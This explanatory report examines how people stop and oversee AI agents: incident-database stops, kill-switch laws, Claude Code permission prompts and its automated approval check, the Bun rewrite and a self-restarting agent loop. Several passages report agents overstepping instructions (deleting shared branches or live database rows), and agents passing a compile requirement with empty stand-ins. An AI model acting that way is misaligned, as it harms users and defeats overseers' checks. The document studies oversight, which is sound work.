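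Fable's withdrawal drew attention partly because such stops are unusual. Perez examined how often people halt AI systems that are doing harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 snapshot held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He used 80 to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400.

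The models first classified each incident by whether AI was central to the harm, and Perez dropped 187 where it was not. For the remaining 1,213, the models recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez settled disagreements using rules set beforehand and decided the hard cases himself.

In 972 incidents, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Perez counted stops strictly. In 2016, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez recorded no stop because the harm was already over. The database is also a record of things that went wrong, and a stop that prevents harm is seldom included because it seldom makes the news. The figure therefore describes reported harms and cannot be used as a failure rate for stops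 in general.

The largest group of the 241 stops, 76, were private decisions. One was Microsoft's decision in 2016 to take its chatbot Tay offline within a day, after it began producing racist messages. Government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts ordered 41. Platforms and cloud companies cut off 34 systems. The smallest group, 32, were automatic cutoffs inside the system, the closest thing to a literal kill switch.

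The 972 incidents without a stop divide into two groups. In 340, a stop was available and nobody used it. Perez has a grim example of this from outside AI: at a station near Boston in February 2026, riders walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing. Either nobody had the legal authority to use or require an existing means of stopping the system, or the technology did not exist yet. Which of these was missing depended heavily on the kind of harm:

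| Kind of harm | Incidents lacking authority | Incidents lacking technology |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

Perez concludes that stopping AI is a legal and institutional problem for most harms. For agents and other systems that act with little supervision, the problem is usually technical, since technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Eighteen of the 51 physical cases in the last column involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly over self-harm or medical advice. A provider can refuse any call to a chatbot, so in these cases it presumably lacked a way to recognise in time which conversation to end.

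The 80 per cent figure is more reliable than the split between law and technology. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 per cent. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases where the models had agreed, and changed the classification of five. Most importantly, under his rules, deepfakes and other fabricated content spread through platforms counted as a legal gap, even though no technology reliably screens such content in advance. He acknowledges that a reader who gives that fact more weight would count many of these cases as technological gaps instead.

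Fable fits his general finding because the means of stopping it existed from the first day. The dispute was over who could order the stop and on what evidence, and the government settled it by using a law written for exports.

### Who may order a stop

Perez also examined forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own safety frameworks. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping AI: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese regulations, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's AI law. Most concern suspending a service or withdrawing a product from the market. Only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean acts provide for halting a system while it is running.

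The best-known provision, Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in courts or education. The supplier must build the system so that the person overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Under a separate article, deployers must suspend a system when they have reason to think it presents a risk. But no public authority may press the button, and the Act doesn't specify what evidence should lead the overseer to press it or, as Perez points out, when operation may resume.

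Article 14 would probably not have helped with Fable. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act treats general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems, and an agent built on such a model does not necessarily count as high-risk. The paper also reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The closest European equivalent to the June order is Article 93, which allows the European Commission to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that disobeys can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

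The United States has no comparable statute. On 23 July 2026, three weeks after Fable's return, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). According to the sponsors' summary, Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

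The bill has not become law. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists it as under deliberation, and Perez wrote on 4 October that Congress had not enacted a federal regime for stopping AI. If the bill passes, a developer that hosts its own model could comply by refusing calls, much as Anthropic did in June. A developer that had published its model's weights could not refuse calls to copies that other people had downloaded.

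## Permission prompts in Claude Code: requests that people start but do not review

When Anthropic refused calls to Fable 5, it stopped everyone's work at once. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, have much finer control. Claude Code reads and edits a project's files and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, by default, it asked for permission before it changed a file or ran a command. If users read these prompts, they would decide on each risky step of a run as well as on its start. But they nearly always click yes, according to figures Anthropic has published.

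### What a permission prompt asks

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing login test. Claude Code reads a few files, then pauses and displays a prompt to approve a command that would install a software package. The developer can allow the command, allow it and turn off prompts for similar commands, or refuse. She allows it, and a minute later a prompt to approve a file edit appears. One request can produce dozens of these prompts.

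The user chose the goal when she typed the request, but by the time a permission prompt appears, the agent has already chosen the step, and she can only allow or block it. To decide well, she has to work out what the command would do on her machine. If it would delete a folder called "old", the prompt shows the folder's name but not whether another project still uses it. Finding out might take five minutes, while clicking "allow" takes a second. The prompt gives her a chance to review the command, but her click doesn't show whether she did.

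Reviewing the finished code doesn't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully review most or all of the generated code, 61 per cent also said they often approve at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than others, possibly because heavy users hear of more incidents and also face more prompts. The survey shows that developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always review its actions carefully, though the sample was not representative and "at least one type" is an easy threshold to meet.

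### Approval rates

Users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent. Claude Code can also present plans for approval, and users reject 39 per cent of them. Anthropic concludes that many users click through permission prompts by reflex.

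A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users aren't reviewing prompts. If only one command in 10,000 is dangerous, someone who studied every prompt would still approve nearly all of them. Users also reject plans for reasons that don't apply to most commands. A developer may turn down a safe plan because she would rather fix the problem another way, and she can tell this from reading a few paragraphs of ordinary English. The 39 per cent figure does show that users readily push back when asked something they can judge.

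The approval rate also excludes prompts that users have turned off. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of people who actively used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allow anything that runs through Python or Node, and an agent can write a Python program that does almost anything, including deleting files. About 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed.

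For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they make these decisions. The practitioners adjusted their scrutiny to the consequences of an action and the importance of the task, but also to how much they trusted the agent and how rushed they were. Salerno and her co-authors warn that someone who keeps approving may just be tired, so software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. A "don't ask again" button turns approval into a lasting preference when the user is most fed up with being asked.

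### The planted command

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers used Claude Code in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

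The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated check, a separate AI model that decides whether an agent's action may go ahead. The check blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
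| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, about 5 per cent, a lower rate than for the commands it blocked. Combining human review with the check would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

The testers also did worse later in sessions, blocking about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like fatigue or habit, but each tester met only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been approving requests quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly assigned when the planted command appeared.

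The study has other weaknesses. Anthropic sells Claude Code, designed the automated check and wanted to justify making it the default. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command wiped it, whereas developers with their own work at risk would presumably look harder. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the results can't show whether everyone catches one dangerous command in seven or a seventh of people catch them all. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers in this experiment refused harmless commands, although a tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100 per cent.

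These weaknesses make 13.6 per cent a poor estimate of how a professional treats her own project, but they less easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points. Salerno and her co-authors describe a separate experiment with a similar result, in which Yan had 113 participants supervise a simulated day of agent actions. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped what the agent was supposed to do. Yan also let people write their own rules in advance, but those rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer.

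How much damage gets through depends on how common dangerous commands are. Suppose that users face 100,000 prompts a day and that one command in 10,000 is dangerous, a rate chosen only for illustration:

dangerous commands per day = 100,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10

passed by people = 10 × (1 − 0.136) ≈ 8.6

passed by the check = 10 × (1 − 0.89) ≈ 1.1

People would also refuse about 3,000 prompts a day at the measured refusal rate of 3 per cent, and only one or two of those refusals would stop anything dangerous. In Anthropic's March tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. At that rate, it would wrongly block about 400 a day here.

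The advantage of the check shrinks if agents do more once they no longer wait for clicks. At eight times the volume, the check would let through 8.8 dangerous commands a day, slightly more than people let through before. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted the check submit about 25 per cent more finished code changes. That is far less than an eightfold increase, although the number of commands may grow faster than the number of finished changes.

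### How people supervise as they gain experience

A user can supervise an agent by approving each action, or by letting it work, watching what it does and interrupting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used millions of interactions to examine how people divide their effort between the two.

Anthropic measured how long turns last in Claude Code. A turn is roughly a run: it begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. An agent that acts every five seconds would take 9 actions in a median turn and 540 in a 45-minute one. For most requests, control returns to the person before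 much has happened, so the oversight problem is in a small number of long runs.

New users let Claude Code work without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5 per cent of turns to around 9 per cent.

Anthropic also found less supervision on harder work when it examined individual actions by agents that customers had built on its models. Some form of human involvement was present in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 per cent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

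A pessimist would say oversight is disappearing. People check less as they get used to the tool, and they check least on complicated tasks, where an agent has the most opportunities to make mistakes. Gwern predicted in the tool AI debate that users would check less as their trust grew.

Anthropic argues instead that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the run and stepping in when something needs correcting. Approving 500 steps one by one is impractical, and experienced users interrupt nearly twice as often as new ones, so they are evidently still paying attention. The company therefore advises regulators not to require approval of every action, because that would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

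The interruptions show that people are present and paying some attention, but not that they would notice a dangerous command. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 per cent, users interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had already got what they needed. In most of these cases, users were steering Claude towards better work. Anthropic adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

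Watching also can't replace approval for every kind of action. An observer can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes rewriting the wrong file and restore the old version, but a command that deletes a customer database may finish before she has read it. Anthropic judged that only 0.8 per cent of its customers' agent actions were irreversible, so interrupting could work for the great majority. Someone needs to decide on the irreversible ones beforehand, and users who turn off all prompts lose the chance to do so.

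The agent also influences when a person checks its work. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These stops help when the agent is unsure for good reason, but not when it is confident and wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

### More work than reviewers can read

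Developers could in principle review the finished work instead of each step. In most companies, a programmer submits changes as a *pull request*, a proposal to merge new code into the shared version, and a colleague looks at it first. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests submitted by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026 at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year.

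The company roughly reached its target after ten months. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent.

Much of the remaining human review was thin. He and his co-authors count a review as substantive if the reviewer wrote at least one comment. By this measure, the share of pull requests with a substantive review fell from about 39 to about 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers may read carefully before approving without comment, but the larger workload makes that less likely.

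For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it had about 310 a year later. If the review rates above apply to the same two periods, the number with a substantive human review rose from 39 to about 65, even though their share fell. The number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written pull requests were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss many defects and the long-term work of maintaining the code. Their study also covered only one company, which was keen on AI and gave its engineers unlimited access to it.

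AI authorship may not be the main cause of the decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed pull requests at 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written ones less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors produced much of the gap. Reviewers' comments per line fell for every type of pull request, including human-written ones, which fits a general shortage of attention better than greater leniency towards AI-written code.

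### Why clearer displays help less than expected

If people miss errors because logs of an agent's work are tedious to read, clearer logs should help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this with a web-browsing agent in three studies of 12 people each.

In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct figure. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

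The researchers then tried three ways to summarise the agent's work. Participants recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the steps looked reasonable, so displaying the steps more clearly could wrongly reassure them.

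In the last study, participants using an improved version of the checklist found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Each study had only 12 people, so the exact percentages mean little. But the participants were in a laboratory and their main job was to check the agent, which should have made them more attentive than a developer in a hurry to finish.

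Real supervision is less orderly than a laboratory task. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar and colleagues describe it as a set of improvised habits that begins when a developer configures the agent and plans the work with it, before there is any output to check. A developer who gives the agent access to only one folder prevents many bad commands without reading any prompts. Anthropic's counts of approvals and interruptions leave out this earlier work, so they may understate how much control people keep.

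### Whether overseeing wears out the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem gets worse with time because overseeing an agent erodes the abilities that oversight requires. The paper builds on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. When a machine does the routine work, its operator loses practice and stops following what is going on, but still has to take over in rare emergencies, which are the hardest cases. A developer who has approved an agent's code for a year may have forgotten how the system works by the time it breaks.

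The paper also describes a second mechanism, in which approvals feed back into training. If a company treats approval as a sign of success, a tired person's click counts as much as a careful person's. Training may then favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next person less likely to look closely. This could happen without anyone intending it. The mechanism is a hypothesis about how developers might train agents, and the paper has no measurements of the complete loop.

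The evidence for lasting damage is also weaker than the slogan "oversight degrades the overseer" implies. Much of it comes from older kinds of automation, from studies of people writing or making decisions with AI, and from developers' own accounts of boredom. The declines in Anthropic's experiment and at He's company have simpler explanations than a loss of skill. A tester who misses a command after 50 prompts may do fine the next morning, and a reviewer with twice the work has half the time for each item.

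Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing. This doubt is more persuasive for long runs than for short ones, since a developer whose agent returns control after 45 seconds still gets plenty of practice.

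Their remedies are mostly compatible with either explanation. They propose breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and grouping related actions so that a person can judge them together. The high rejection rate for plans somewhat supports grouping, since a plan covers many steps at once. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether the overseer catches them, as Anthropic did with its testers. An employer could do this routinely and give anyone who misses the error a rest, though Mitchell and her co-authors warn that it could also be used for workplace surveillance.

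Another proposal is that the person overseeing an agent should not benefit from approving its work. This would be difficult to apply to Claude Code, because a developer at a permission prompt wants her task finished, and every refusal delays it.

### Handing the approval to an automated check

Anthropic responded by taking most approvals away from the user. *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the automated check as an optional preview for teams, intended for people who wanted to start a large task and walk away. In auto mode, the agent can freely read files and edit code within the project, because users can reverse those edits. Most other actions, including shell commands, go through the check first.

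The check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the check to approve an action. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first flags. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it has to stop and ask the user.

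The user's request becomes more important under this arrangement because the check treats anything the agent decides on its own as unauthorised unless the user's words cover it. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (unused parallel versions of the code), and the agent tried to delete a set of them from the shared server. Auto mode would block this, since the user might have meant only the copies on her own machine. The user still starts the run and sets its limits through her wording, but a machine interprets those limits.

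In March, Anthropic tested the check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and it let 17 per cent through. In most of the failures that Anthropic examined, the check had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, asking an agent to tidy up a pull request is not consent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and that it was arguably a step backwards for someone who did review every action carefully.

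By August the company was comparing the check with typical users instead of careful ones. Besides the planted-command study, it examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and they may keep manual approval on for their riskiest work, which would produce a gap even if the check had no effect.

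Apollo Research also attacked the check with invented cases. Anthropic strengthened the check in response, and its miss rate on these cases fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The cases were deliberately difficult, so the miss rate may be lower in ordinary use.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed that auto mode was better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but pointed out that it still let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. With no permission checks at all, only 0.09 per cent succeeded, which is less than one attack in 720. Because so few attacks succeeded without the checks,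 the test provides little evidence of how much auto mode's check adds.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. People who had already chosen another default kept it unless they agreed to switch, and anyone could return to manual approval. Large companies and customers using the model through cloud services still had to turn auto mode on, though Anthropic planned to change that within about a month. Anthropic continued to advise people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

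On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again for new sessions on individual and team plans. The safety figures it had published were all for Claude Code. Claude Code keeps earlier versions of files, so users can reverse most unwanted edits, but they cannot recall an email sent to the wrong customer this way.

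## The rewriting of Bun in May 2026: long runs from few requests

Jarred Sumner used Claude Code to translate more than half a million lines of code into Rust in 11 days, with up to 64 agents working at once. By comparison, a developer who asks Claude Code to fix a login test usually has control back within a minute. Sumner's project, Bun, runs programs written in JavaScript, the main language of the web, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. The work ran from 3 to 14 May, and Sumner published his account, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, on 8 July (Sumner, 2026).

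Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic was about to sell, so he had reason to describe the result favourably. But he also describes the failures in detail, and anyone can inspect the code.

### What Sumner specified and what he checked

Sumner had written Bun in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory themselves. If they forget, the program slowly uses up the machine's memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it may crash. The Rust language releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to translate Bun's 535,496 lines by hand. He would never have attempted that, because other repairs would have had to wait.

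Sumner made the two main decisions himself. The agents would translate everything at once, and the Rust version would keep the structure of the old one so that people who understood the Zig code could still find their way around. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express each Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude wrote up the result as a guide. Agents produced a second document setting out how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Sumner tried the procedure on three files before asking for all 1,448.

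The rewrite used about 50 workflows, programs that assign tasks to agents in a loop. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two looked for faults, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They once caught code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first translation took about two days, and none of it worked yet. Later workflows dealt with about 16,000 compiler errors and then with the failing tests. At the busiest point, agents saved 695 sets of changes in an hour, or about one every five seconds. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. Someone reading one line a second without sleeping would need 280 hours to read it, which is more than 11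 days.

Sumner relied instead on Bun's existing tests. They were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they worked whatever language Bun was written in. On one Linux system there were 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.4 million checks. The agents had to get all the tests to pass on six combinations of operating system and processor, without skipping or deleting any. Sumner confirmed that the tests were running, tried some commands by hand, and merged the new code into the main version.

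For most of the 11 days, however, he monitored the workflows, read their output for problems, and had Claude change the instructions when he found one. He also read a lot of the new code alongside the old and checked whether the reviewing agents were catching the differences.

### What went wrong

About two minutes into the full translation, the agents began to interfere with one another. One ran a command that set aside unfinished changes in the shared files, another ran the command that brings them back, and then one ran a command that discards them. Sumner had Claude rewrite the workflow to forbid all three commands.

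Later, Sumner asked for all the code to compile, and the agents replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Some of Bun's stress tests also caused trouble because they deliberately exhaust a computer's resources. Sumner used the operating system to limit their memory and processing power, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

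The rewrite also introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has since fixed. One came from a statement that looks nearly the same in Zig and Rust. Zig always runs the code inside it, but Rust's compiler removes the whole statement from the version that users receive. In this case the statement contained a necessary step, so the feature worked in the developers' version but broke in the released one. Another came from a placeholder that an agent had left in the code, which lowered the number of long file names Bun could track from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that limit.

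The new version still seems to be an improvement. By July it had fixed 128 bugs present in the last Zig release. When Sumner had each version build the same project 2,000 times, memory use reached 6,745 megabytes in the old version and 609 in the new one. Claude Code had been running on the Rust version since 17 June, which Willison confirmed by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy. The work up to the merge would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

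### How one request becomes thousands of model calls

No single model call in the Bun project lasted for days. Each one ended, and the software around the model made the next. Suppose a developer asks an agent to translate one file:

1. The software sends the model her request, along with a description of the tools it can use.
2. The model returns text that proposes an action, such as opening the file.
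3. The software carries out the action on the computer.
4. It adds the result, here the contents of the file, to the end of the input.
5. It calls the model again with this longer input, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

The run ends when the model answers without proposing another action, or when a person or a preset limit interrupts it. The developer's request directly caused the first call, and the software made all the others.

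Because the model keeps nothing between calls, the software has to send the whole record every time. Models process text in *tokens*, fragments that average a little less than an English word. If the developer's request and the tool descriptions take up 2,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, the 200th call contains 201,000 tokens, and the 200 calls total 20.3 million.

Sumner's totals show the same pattern. His agents' calls used about 78 billion input tokens, including 72 billion that the provider had already processed for earlier calls and could reuse instead of processing again. He doesn't give the number of calls, but if the average input was 100,000 tokens, there were about 780,000 calls, or more than 15,000 for each workflow.

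A model can accept only a limited amount of input, and a long run eventually reaches that limit. Many agent programs then ask the model to summarise the work so far and continue with the summary in place of the full record. The summary can omit part of the original request. If it omits the developer's instruction to leave the payments folder alone, for example, later calls won't contain that restriction.

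An agent can also delegate by proposing a second agent and writing the request for it. The software gives the second agent a fresh input, and the first agent typically gets back only a report, which keeps its input short. In Sumner's workflows, a program handed out the tasks. The translation used four agents for each of the 1,448 files, for a total of 5,792 assignments, all of which followed from his instruction to repeat the three-file trial on everything.

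### Restarting a finished session

Even an agent that delegates eventually finishes and waits for the user. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how he removed this pause. He wanted 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler from scratch. He wrote a loop of a few lines that started a new session with the same written instructions whenever one ended. The loop also bypassed permission prompts.

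Each session began with no memory of the previous ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep notes on their progress in shared files. An agent claimed a task by creating a small file named after the task, which kept other agents from taking it. No agent was in charge, and most picked whatever problem seemed the most obvious one to work on next.

Over two weeks the loop started nearly 2,000 sessions, about one every ten minutes, and cost just under $20,000. The agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. Carlini put most of his effort into designing tests, watching for mistakes and writing new tests to catch them.

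His loop ran until someone stopped it, although one agent accidentally stopped its own loop with a command that killed every program of the type running it.

With the loop running, nobody decided to start the 1,400th session, and the system kept working without new requests. Human initiation therefore provided neither oversight nor shutdown after the first few minutes. Carlini could still stop the work easily because he knew where the loop was running, and Anthropic could have refused the loop's calls. But he had to act to stop it, whereas an ordinary chatbot goes idle when its user stops sending messages.

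### Time horizons and running time

How much work a person can hand over in one request depends partly on how hard a task the model can complete. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures this with a *time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and defined it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The paper estimated a time horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, then one of the best models, and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

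METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates success to task length:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon and *b* sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. With a horizon of 12 hours and *b* set to 1 for illustration, the model would complete 80 per cent of three-hour tasks.

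On the tasks that METR used until November 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the set contains few very long tasks and METR often had to estimate how long people would need for them. Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours in May (*AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*). METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on these tasks.

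METR's results also depend on how it analyses the data. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. In November it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

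METR's 16-hour horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not by how long a model works on it. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that the agents complete. At four times a person's speed, an agent would finish a 16-hour task in four hours.

An agent can also run for days on work well within its time horizon. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up. It considers a truly long task to be more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

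Much of the Bun project resembled the maths problems. The work would have taken Sumner's three engineers 5,400 hours, at 1,800 working hours a year each, but it divided into files, compiler errors and failing tests that agents could mostly handle separately. The project therefore doesn't show that Fable 5 had a horizon of 5,400 hours. A program can split a large job into many pieces that the model can manage, so a run can be large even when the model's horizon is short.

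Software can retry a task when a test shows that an attempt failed, so a success rate of one half may be enough for unattended work. If attempts were independent, five tries would produce at least one success 97 per cent of the time. In practice they aren't independent. On tasks about as long as GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the agent succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Simple retrying would help only with the mixed third. Sumner's agents had a better chance because each new attempt could use an error message or a reviewer's objections.

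### Fewer starting decisions for the same work

The number of times a person has to start an agent follows from the amount of work that each request covers:

starting decisions = hours of human-equivalent work ÷ hours covered by one request

A project of 1,600 hours is somewhat less than one person's working year. People must decide to start the AI 1,600 times to complete it if each request covers one hour of work, and 100 times if each covers sixteen. Failed runs would raise both numbers, but with equal failure rates, the second would still be a sixteenth of the first.

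For Bun, 5,400 hours across 50 workflows averages 108 hours each. That average overstates how much each request covered, because Sumner also sent many messages to correct running workflows. His port took far more than 50 human decisions, though far fewer than the agents made.

A person who makes fewer decisions can give more thought to each. Ten minutes on each of 1,600 requests would take 267 hours. With 100 requests, she could spend 160 minutes on each in the same total time, which is close to the three hours Sumner spent on his guide. But preparation covers only the problems that someone foresees. Sumner planned carefully and still didn't anticipate that his agents would throw away each other's work, which he found out by watching them.

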